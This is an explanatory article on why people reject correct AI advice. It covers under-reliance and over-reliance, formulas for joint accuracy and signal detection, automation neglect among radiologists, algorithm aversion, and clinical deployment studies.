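# When people reject correct AI advice, and whether explanations help

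## When a person decides whether to accept a machine's advice

Organisations often use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise a person who makes the decision. In German breast screening, for example, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and from July 2021 radiologists at 12 screening sites could use software with an AI "safety net". If a radiologist has judged the images normal but the AI system rates them highly suspicious, the software then shows an alert, marks the region and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can accept the alert, which sends the case to a conference of colleagues, or reject it and keep the original reading.

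Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted 2,233 such alerts up to February 2023. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, among which doctors found 204 breast cancers, and rejected the other 1,156. When the study came out, nobody knew how many of those rejections were right. Some presumably spared healthy women a recall, and others may have missed a cancer. Finding out takes two to three years of follow-up, so a radiologist who rejects an alert may wait that long for *outcome feedback*, which means learning the right answer after a case.

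The radiologist in this arrangement is a *gatekeeper*, the person who receives a machine's recommendation and decides whether it takes effect. Good advice improves a decision only if the gatekeeper accepts it, but the gatekeeper may be unable to tell that it is good. This difficulty can be called "the gatekeeping problem", though that is not an established term. Researchers mostly discuss it as part of reliance on AI.

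Designers disagree about what would help. Some want to give the gatekeeper an *explanation*, meaning anything shown with a recommendation to show why the system made it, such as marked regions of an image, the features that influenced it most, or a paragraph of written reasoning. A recommendation without an explanation is a *bare recommendation*, even if it includes a confidence score. Other designers would present the advice differently or give the decision to someone else. Another option is to keep the human veto and accept some loss of accuracy. Choosing among these remedies requires a way to describe what went wrong when a person and a machine decide badly together.

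### Four outcomes

The gatekeeper can accept or reject advice that is correct or incorrect, which gives four possible outcomes. Rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*, and accepting incorrect advice is *over-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, defines the terms the same way. An *override* is any final decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, so it can introduce an error or prevent one.

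Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four outcomes in an experiment where 240 people judged the prices of used cars. They chose the cars so that the AI system's advice was right exactly 75% of the time. As shares of all trials, the results were:

| | Participant accepts | Participant overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct (75%) | 54.2% | 20.8% (under-reliance) |
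| Advice is incorrect (25%) | 15.3% (over-reliance) | 9.7% |

The participants' final answers were right in 63.9% of trials, 11.1 percentage points less than if they had accepted all the advice. Rejecting correct advice lowered their accuracy by 20.8 points, and catching errors raised it by 9.7.

That doesn't justify abolishing overrides, since 9.7% of trials ended in the right answer only because the person rejected the advice. Professionals also reject both correct and incorrect advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms on which either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked suspicious spots. The researchers used old cases whose answers they knew from pathology or two years of follow-up, so they could check whether each acceptance or rejection was correct.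 The reviewing radiologists dismissed 13 AI marks that were on real cancers. They also corrected the AI in 29 of 46 readings where it had marked a coarse, harmless calcium deposit.

A person can appear to accept advice that did not influence them. If a car buyer already thinks a price is fair and the AI system then rates it as fair, the buyer's final answer matches the advice, but the advice may have had nothing to do with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore classifies each case by the person's initial decision, the advice and the final decision, and treats reliance as impossible to infer when the initial decision and the advice agree. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same restriction by defining a person's level of reliance as the probability of going with the machine given that the person and the machine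 disagree.

Acceptance rates depend heavily on which trials are counted. Mishra and colleagues' participants followed about 72% of correct advice, but that figure covers every trial, including those where a participant would have given the same answer unaided. Acceptance rates are much lower when only disagreements are counted, and these rates are a better guide to how people decide whether to accept advice.

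### Advice that proves correct and advice that was well founded

The four outcomes depend on whether the advice turns out to be right, which can be unfair to the person deciding. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of two loan applications with identical details. The AI system predicts that both borrowers are unlikely to default, but one repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the lender was right to accept the advice in the first case and wrong in the second, despite having no way to tell the two apart.

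Under the paper's alternative definition, reliance is appropriate when a person accepts advice from a machine that can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. If a person has been right 60% of the time and a machine 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the machine's advice when unsure, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

The German alerts make the same point with real numbers. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, so by outcome roughly four in five were false alarms. But screening found cancer in only about 6 of every 1,000 women overall. A warning that goes with a one-in-five chance of cancer is well worth acting on, even though it will usually prove wrong. (The 19% describes alerts that radiologists chose to accept, and the rejected ones may well have been weaker.)

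Guo and colleagues also argue that grading by outcome can lead researchers to the wrong fix. Suppose a machine is right in 75% of cases, and the person deciding whether to accept its advice overrides correct advice in 10% of all cases, overrides incorrect advice in 5%, and accepts incorrect advice in 20%. The team is then right 70% of the time. Two thirds of its errors come from accepting incorrect advice, so a researcher who sorts the errors by type will probably conclude that people should be more sceptical. Yet the team would have scored 75% by accepting everything, so its shortfall against the machine comes entirely from rejecting too much.

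Experiments still mostly grade people's decisions by their outcomes. This is reasonable for counting good and bad decisions over hundreds of cases, because the researchers know the right answers and good and bad luck roughly cancel. It is much less reliable for judging one doctor's decision about one patient.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways a team of person and machine can succeed. *Augmentation* means that the two together do better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that they do better than either one alone.

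In one experiment in their collection, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI system alone 73%. People who saw the AI system's predictions were right 69% of the time, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI system alone. In a bird-identification task with the same interface and an equally accurate AI system, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%, better than either alone.

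On average, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Teams beat people alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better party alone by 0.23. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI across 420 almost entirely different papers, with a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. The evidence for this shortfall is much thinner than for the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a score for the AI system working alone.

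The missing score matters in practice because, without testing the AI alone, a hospital can't tell whether its doctors improve on the AI's accuracy or lower it. Learning that AI raised the doctors' accuracy shows only augmentation.

### A formula for joint accuracy

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a short formula that shows how a team can land between its two members. It applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Write $p_H$ for the share of cases that the person gets right alone and $p_{AI}$ for the share that the machine gets right alone. Two more quantities describe the person's behaviour when the two disagree. The hit rate, HR, is the rate at which the person accepts the machine's advice when the advice is correct. The false alarm rate, FAR, is the rate at which the person accepts it when it is incorrect. Joint accuracy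 is then

$$p_H\,p_{AI} \;+\; p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\mathrm{FAR}) \;+\; (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\cdot\mathrm{HR}$$

Each term is one way the team can end up right. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a machine is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that the HR is 0.34 and the FAR is 0.20, the average rates that Berger and colleagues measured across ten datasets.

| How the team ends up right | Term | Value |
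|---|---|---|
| Person and machine are both right | $p_H\,p_{AI}$ | 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 |
| Person is right, machine is wrong, person rejects the advice | $p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\mathrm{FAR})$ | 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.084 |
| Person is wrong, machine is right, person accepts the advice | $(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\cdot\mathrm{HR}$ | 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.34 = 0.087 |
| Joint accuracy | | 0.766 |

The team scores about 0.77. This counts as augmentation because it beats the person's 0.70, but not as synergy because it falls well short of the machine's 0.85. The calculation has no term for cases where both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they make the same mistake and the gatekeeper has no disagreement to resolve.

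Two extreme gatekeepers are a useful check on the formula. Someone who always accepts has an HR and a FAR of 1 and scores 0.85, the machine's own accuracy. Someone who always rejects has an HR and a FAR of 0 and scores 0.70. A perfect gatekeeper, with an HR of 1 and a FAR of 0, would score 0.955 and fail only when the person and the machine are both wrong. That is about ten points better than the machine alone, whereas the person in the example does no better than the machine.

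Most of the loss comes from the last kind of case. The person is wrong and the machine right in 25.5% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 10.5%, so the machine is right about 71% of the time when the two disagree. That is below its overall 85%, so a gatekeeper is correct to sense that contested advice is less reliable. But 71% is still well above even odds, and this gatekeeper rejects about 70% of contested advice. If FAR stayed at 0.20, HR would have to rise from 0.34 to about 0.67 for the team just to match the machine.

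The formula assumes that people keep their answer when the machine agrees with it, which seems safe enough. It also assumes that the person and the machine err independently, so that an error by one does not make the other more likely to err on the same case. This second assumption is surely false for many tasks, since a blurred scan is hard for everybody, but it has little effect on the score in the example. If shared errors make each kind of disagreement five percentage points rarer, joint accuracy drops only from 0.766 to 0.759. The perfect gatekeeper's accuracy drops more, from 0.955 to 0.905, because there are fewer mistakes that one party could catch for the other.

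### Discrimination and response bias

A person can make poor decisions about a machine's advice because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they have a fair sense of which advice is good but still reject most of it. These failures need different remedies, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

*Discrimination* is how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice, and it appears as a gap between HR and FAR. Someone who accepts 90% of correct advice and 90% of incorrect advice has no discrimination. *Response bias* is a person's general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality, and a change in it moves HR and FAR up or down together. The gatekeeper in the worked example has some discrimination (HR 0.34, FAR 0.20) and a strong bias towards rejecting advice.

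That bias lowers the gatekeeper's score enough that tossing a coin over every disagreement would do slightly better. The coin would accept half of the correct advice and half of the incorrect advice, so it would have no ability to discriminate between them, yet it would score 0.775.

The two concepts come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs for errors, and Berger and colleagues follow them. The model supposes that each piece of contested advice strikes the gatekeeper as more or less convincing. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The gatekeeper sets a threshold and accepts whatever lies above it. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres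 of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is how far the threshold sits from the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the person leans towards rejecting, and a negative *c* means the reverse. With *z* standing for the conversion of a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve (0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1), the formulas are

$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FAR})\,]$$

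For the gatekeeper in the example, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* is about 0.63. If the threshold becomes neutral and discrimination stays the same, HR rises to 0.58 and FAR to 0.42. The team's accuracy rises from 0.77 to 0.81, although the person is no better at judging advice. Lowering the threshold further keeps raising accuracy until it peaks at 0.85, the machine's own accuracy. At that point the person accepts nearly everything, about 99% of the correct advice and 97% of the incorrect.

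With discrimination this weak, no threshold makes the team noticeably more accurate than the machine alone. To match the machine's accuracy while still rejecting 80% of its incorrect advice, this gatekeeper would need a *d′* of about 1.28, three times its current value.

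## How often people refuse correct advice, and why

When people disagree with an AI system, they mostly keep their own answer, whether or not the system is right. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, and found disagreement in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

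The 80% is weak evidence of good judgement, because people who refuse most advice will also refuse most bad advice. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. People refused correct advice in roughly 14 of every 100 cases and accepted wrong advice in 2 or 3. Their refusals also prevented about 10 errors per 100 cases. If they had adopted the AI's answer at every disagreement, they would have been right in 3 or 4 more cases per 100. The net loss from refusing so much advice was small because these AI systems were wrong in nearly four out of ten disagreements.

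### What the 34% figure rests on

The ten datasets come from studies published between 2019 and 2024.

| Task | Who decided | AI system | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a beer or book review positive? (two datasets) | Online workers | RoBERTa, a small language model adapted to classify text | 84% |
| Is a hotel review genuine? | Online workers | Simple classifier using word counts | 87% |
| Is a news headline true? | US adults | ChatGPT 3.5 | 52% |
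| Is a video a deepfake? | Online participants | Winning model from a deepfake-detection contest | 78% |
| Will police rearrest an offender within three years? | Online workers | Logistic regression | 67% |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? (two datasets) | Dermatologists | Image-recognition networks | 83% and 80% |
| Is a bowel lesion an adenoma, which can turn cancerous? (two datasets) | Endoscopists, expert and less experienced | Diagnostic system for colonoscopy video | 79% |

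ChatGPT scored 52% partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, and it was unsure about 65% of the true headlines. All of these systems are old, and most are far simpler than the AI models people now consult.

With the same habits, people would fall further short of a stronger adviser's accuracy. In the earlier worked example, a person who was right 70% of the time reached a joint accuracy of about 0.77 with a machine that was right 85% of the time. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, the same person would reach only 0.79, because they would still refuse two thirds of the corrections. People might accept more advice from a machine they know to be that good, but the ten datasets don't show whether they would.

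The 34% is also partly inferred. In six datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could see who switched. In the other four, the researchers compared one group that had advice with another that didn't. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI about a review, and only 30% of the advised group do, then about a quarter of the people who could have switched did so. Some cases gave impossible or undefined rates, for instance because nobody in the unaided group disagreed, and the researchers set these to zero, which lowered the average in some cases and raised it in others. The figure is therefore no more precise than "about a third", although people tended to stick with their first answer in all ten datasets.

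### The pull of one's own answer

Psychologists were measuring how far people move towards advice long before the adviser was a machine. In the usual experiment a participant makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

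Someone who first guesses 1,000, hears 1,400 from an adviser and settles on 1,100 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, but people usually give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's. Research on this tendency includes Harvey and Fischer (1997) and a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues (2023), both of which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cites alongside research on algorithms.

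Giving correct advice little weight does more harm in a yes-or-no decision than in a numerical estimate. Someone who moves their estimate a quarter of the way toward the advice still gains some accuracy, but a doctor who becomes only a little less sure of a wrong diagnosis still gives it.

One result from the pooled data suggests that people are much less likely to accept a correct answer when they have already given a wrong one. Berger and colleagues looked at how a second person judged the same cases without seeing the AI's advice. Where the first person was wrong and the AI was right, the second person gave the correct answer 71% of the time, but only 34% of those who had started with the wrong answer accepted the correct one from the AI.

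The fresh judges were no sharper, though. Where the AI was wrong and the first person was right, they sided with the AI 53% of the time. Putting the 71% and the 53% into the signal detection formulas as if they were acceptance rates gives a discrimination of about 0.48, against 0.43 for people who received advice. Response bias differs far more. It is about −0.31 for the fresh judges, a mild lean towards the AI's answer, and 0.63 for the people with an answer to defend. (The comparison is only formal, since the fresh judges were solving the case and not assessing advice.)

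One reason people refuse correct advice is that they overrate what they know. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring about an experiment in which an AI system showed human fact-checkers its probability that a statement was true. When the system was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a probability of 95%. Moehring and colleagues compared the fact-checkers' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability. Most of the difference arose because the fact-checkers were overconfident, treating their own information as much more accurate than it was.

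Support from another source can entrench a mistake further. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. Overall, teams with a wrong first answer failed to adopt a correct suggestion only 3.9% of the time. But if one of the agents had backed the team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, and the strongest teams were especially prone to it. (Both figures can hold only if such backing was rare, or if the 3.9% is a share of some wider set of decisions.)

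The 3.9% is far below the 66% of correct advice that people refused in the pooled datasets. The task probably explains much of the gap. Trivia experts who can't recall a name will often recognise it when they see it, but a skin lesion is no easier to read after an AI has classified it as malignant. The players also saw explanations and could discuss the answer, so we can't tell from the tournament which of these conditions kept refusals low.

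### After the adviser makes a mistake

People also lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it fail, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called *algorithm aversion*. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) reports their finding that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it demonstrably outperformed human judgement. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that some people refuse an algorithm they know to be more accurate, and are materially worse off for it.

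If one visible error is enough to put someone off, hardly any adviser will keep its users. A machine that is right 85% of the time has a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases, and one that is right 95% of the time still has a 64% chance. Such a machine can keep its users because they often don't find out about its mistakes. A radiologist who waits two years for outcome feedback has little opportunity to be put off, unless the machine makes a mistake that is obvious at once.

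In the fast rounds of Gor and colleagues' tournament, any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it, and a team could mute an AI agent it no longer trusted. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

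Muting the AI agents was mostly sensible, even though it looks like aversion to AI. When agents interrupted, they were wrong 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for humans. Eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. If anything, teams waited too long, since 73% of muting decisions came after the ideal moment.

Dropping an adviser after an error is a bias only if the adviser is still likely to do better than the alternative. How much confidence a user should lose depends on what the user already knows. Suppose a new user can't tell whether a machine errs 10% or 30% of the time. One mistake triples the odds that it is the worse machine, so the user should lose some confidence. Someone who has watched the same machine over a thousand cases should barely react. Dietvorst and colleagues' result is evidence of bias because people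 turned away from the algorithm even when the evidence showed that it was better.

### Radiologists who listened and did not improve

Gatekeepers can also refuse good advice because they misjudge how much information a prediction contains. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each condition, such as an abnormal cloudiness in the lung, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

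The researchers varied what the radiologists saw beside the X-ray. Sometimes they added the predictions of CheXpert, a 2019 AI system, as a bare list of probabilities. Sometimes they added the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not use. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

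CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction with a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Disregard for the AI, distrust of it and weak incentives do not explain why the radiologists rejected correct advice. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them. Only 16% thought the AI inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

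Seeing the AI's predictions didn't change radiologists' accuracy on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was unsure. More information can't make an ideal reasoner do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays both with and without the AI's predictions. They fitted a model in which the radiologist's final belief depends on the AI's evidence and on the radiologist's own reading, each with a weight:

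$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds from own reading})$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The radiologists had a *d* of 0.88, close to ideal, but a *b* of only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI *automation neglect*.

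Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a prediction that is eight times as common among patients who have the condition as among those who don't. If this is entirely new information, the odds should rise to 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, they rise only to about 1 to 2, or 34%. If the radiologist orders follow-up only above 50%, the advice doesn't change the decision. In the four outcomes this would count as a refusal, even though the advice raised the radiologist's estimate.

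Some predictions did harm because radiologists in effect counted the same evidence twice, which the researchers call *signal dependence neglect*. The radiologist and the AI are looking at the same X-ray, so much of the evidence behind the AI's prediction is already in the radiologist's own estimate. Neglect alone can't explain the harm, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

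A radiologist might see a faint shadow and estimate a 30% chance of a condition that affects 10% of patients. If the AI also estimates 30%, based only on the same shadow, the radiologist should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence will revise upwards, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. Giving the AI full weight would raise the estimate to 62%, and using the weights from the experiment would raise it to about 40%. The radiologists in the experiment behaved similarly. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

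The estimated size of the neglect depends on the model. Assuming that radiologists allow for the overlap doubles the estimate of *b* to 0.53, but that version fits the data much worse and can't reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions. In every version the researchers tried, radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than full weight.

Because radiologists have both biases at once, telling them to trust the AI more is risky. It would help when the AI has detected something they missed, but it would also make the double counting worse, as the 62% in the example shows.

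The fact-checkers refused advice they should have taken because they overrated themselves. The radiologists did so because they underrated the AI, though they had a fair idea of how accurate their own readings were. Moehring's explanation to Krass was that radiologists spend years making this kind of judgement and learn how far to trust their own. They had no such experience with the AI and had seen only some performance figures and 50 example cases.

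### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite of aversion, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* takes its definition from their work: people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a person.

This conflicts with the 34% less than it might seem, because it compares one adviser with another, whereas a gatekeeper compares an adviser's view with their own. Someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still reject both in favour of their own view. However, *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) notes that some people prefer an AI system's conclusions even to their own.

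Several proposed explanations of when each tendency appears focus on the task. *Who's Sense is This?* notes that Dietvorst and colleagues asked about university admissions and Logg and colleagues about hit songs, and infers that people turn against algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences. This is a guess, because the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, notably in whether participants had seen the algorithm fail. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* reports that Castelo and colleagues (2019) found more aversion for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight.

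*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, offers a more general rule. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that personal treatment is unnecessary. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

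The rule depends on how capable people *think* the AI is. This matters especially for gatekeepers, because they compare the AI with themselves. An overconfident fact-checker may think the AI is better than people in general but not better than they are. A doctor who believes that a patient is a special case will see a need for personal treatment, even if the patient is not unusual.

A newer meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pools 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person offered AI would respond less favourably than a randomly chosen person offered the human alternative about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The meta-analysis also argues that the aversion varies strongly with context, is changing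 quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

A dislike that mild can't explain why people refuse two thirds of correct advice. Consumer studies also mostly measure preferences, and someone who would prefer a human doctor may still accept a correct diagnosis from an AI. In the radiology experiment, most of the radiologists thought well of the AI but still gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so persuading them to like AI more would probably not have helped.

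### Refusals at work

The harm from refusing correct advice is hard to measure outside an experiment, because cases where someone refuses advice often get no follow-up. Economists call this the *selective labels problem*, and Agarwal and colleagues give it as a reason for running an experiment instead of studying hospital records. Patients get further tests mostly when a doctor already suspects something. The German mammography alerts have the same problem, because only the accepted ones went on to a conference. Counting cancers only among the cases that somebody pursued would make the refusals look harmless.

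Professionals can also refuse advice by never looking at it, which workplace studies can record more easily than the rejection of advice already seen. In Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, clinicians could consult a generative AI tool about diagnosis and treatment. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that they used it in 47% of visits eight months after its introduction. A fair number of clinicians bypassed it because they felt confident about the patient's complaint. They may have been favoring their own judgment over advice, as people do in laboratory studies, or they may have been right that they needed no help.

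Tiredness and workload matter too. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

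Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it half the time at the start of a shift would open it about one time in five four hours later. Use also more than halved over the month. Yesil attributes this overall decline to fatigue, but doctors get tired during every shift, in the first week as much as in the fourth, so fatigue alone doesn't explain it. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have decided that opening the system usually wasn't worth the time. They still used it selectively, and the odds that they would open it were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation.

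The trial also found no clear harm. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. Consultations took about nine minutes less with the system, but that difference could have been due to chance. It isn't clear how much the unopened advice would have helped in this department if doctors had read it.

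## When the person deciding is less accurate than the machine

Recognising a correct answer takes much of the same knowledge as finding it. A trainee who can't tell a harmless mole from a melanoma has little basis for judging a machine's diagnosis. So the people who would gain most from advice may be the least able to tell when it is right.

The formula for joint accuracy shows that less accurate people lose a lot even if they judge advice as well as anyone else. We can see this by keeping the machine (85% accurate) and the acceptance rates (an HR of 0.34 and a FAR of 0.20) from the earlier example and varying only the gatekeeper's own accuracy.

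| Gatekeeper alone | Team | Gain over gatekeeper alone | Difference from machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66.4% | +11.4 points | −18.6 points |
| 70% | 76.6% | +6.6 points | −8.4 points |
| 90% | 90.2% | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |

The least accurate gatekeeper gains the most from the advice and also wastes the most of it. Only the gatekeeper who is 90% accurate does better with the advice than the machine does alone, and that gatekeeper would have done almost as well without it.

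The team's lead over the machine is the share of cases in which a refusal prevents an error minus the share in which it causes one:

$$p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\mathrm{FAR}) \;-\; (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,(1-\mathrm{HR})$$

In 100 cases, refusals by the gatekeeper who is 55% accurate prevent about 7 errors and cause about 25. The machine is right in 82% of its disagreements with this gatekeeper, but in only 39% of its disagreements with the gatekeeper who is 90% accurate.

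For the veto to do more good than harm, the 55% gatekeeper would have to refuse incorrect advice at 4.6 times the rate at which they refuse correct advice. The 70% gatekeeper would need a ratio of 2.4, and the 90% gatekeeper could refuse both kinds equally often and still beat the machine. With the acceptance rates in the example, the ratio is only 1.2 for all three. That is good enough for someone who is right at least 82% of the time. (Above about 91%, the gatekeeper would do better to ignore the machine altogether.)

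### A reversal in the experiments

Laboratory experiments show the same reversal. Vaccaro and colleagues' average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations (370 effects, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) combines two opposite results. Human-AI teams fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, but they beat people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate.

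People who were less accurate than the AI outperformed people working alone by 0.74 when they had its help. They would have done even better by copying its answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, gave the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This may be correct, but the reversal doesn't prove it. The three gatekeepers in the table have identical acceptance rates and still show the reversal, because they differ in how often they are right themselves.

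The experiment with fake hotel reviews and bird images, described earlier, is a better test because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. If people and the AI erred independently, they disagreed on 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the bird images. On that assumption, participants must have correctly settled about 60% of the hotel disagreements and 86% of the bird disagreements to reach the team scores of 69% and 90%.

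| | Hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| Disagreements that people settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Result of always siding with the more accurate party | 69% | 61% |

People judging hotel reviews did worse than if they had always sided with the AI. People identifying birds did far better than if they had always kept their own answer, so they must have been good at telling when the AI was right. This supports Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation, although the tasks differ in more than people's skill. A person can check a suggested species against the bird's markings in the picture, but a fake review may contain nothing that shows it is fake.

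People sometimes refuse to defer to a machine that they know to be better, and poor judgement of advice doesn't explain this. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article by psychologists, argues that they refuse mainly because the person responsible for a decision wants to contribute something to it, and simply approving the machine's answer feels wrong. The article uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it. It cites the same pattern among novice and expert baggage screeners, and among people checking whether two photographs show the same face. The article's explanation is plausible, but a wish to contribute is hard to separate from a belief that the machine is wrong.

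The average of 0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because about 98% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. The type of task accounts for some of this variation. Teams fell short by 0.27 when they chose among fixed options, as a gatekeeper does, but did better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure is based on 34 effects and could be due to chance. Showing an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference. A later re-analysis revisits this finding by separating experiments with outcome feedback from those without.

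The meta-analysis is also a historical baseline, because AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023 and people's unaided accuracy presumably hasn't. More of the people deciding whether to accept AI advice are now likely to be less accurate than the AI, and in that situation the teams did worse than the AI alone.

### When advice costs more than it adds

Advice can also leave a person worse off than having no advice at all. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain when this happens by splitting the effect of AI help into two parts:

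$$\text{gain from AI help} = \text{value of the information it adds} - \text{cost of misusing it}$$

The first part is how much the AI's signal would improve the decisions of a perfect reasoner who already knew everything the person knows. The second is the loss from misusing that signal, measured by how far the person's actual decisions depart from the perfect reasoner's. If the loss is larger than the improvement, the person would have decided better alone.

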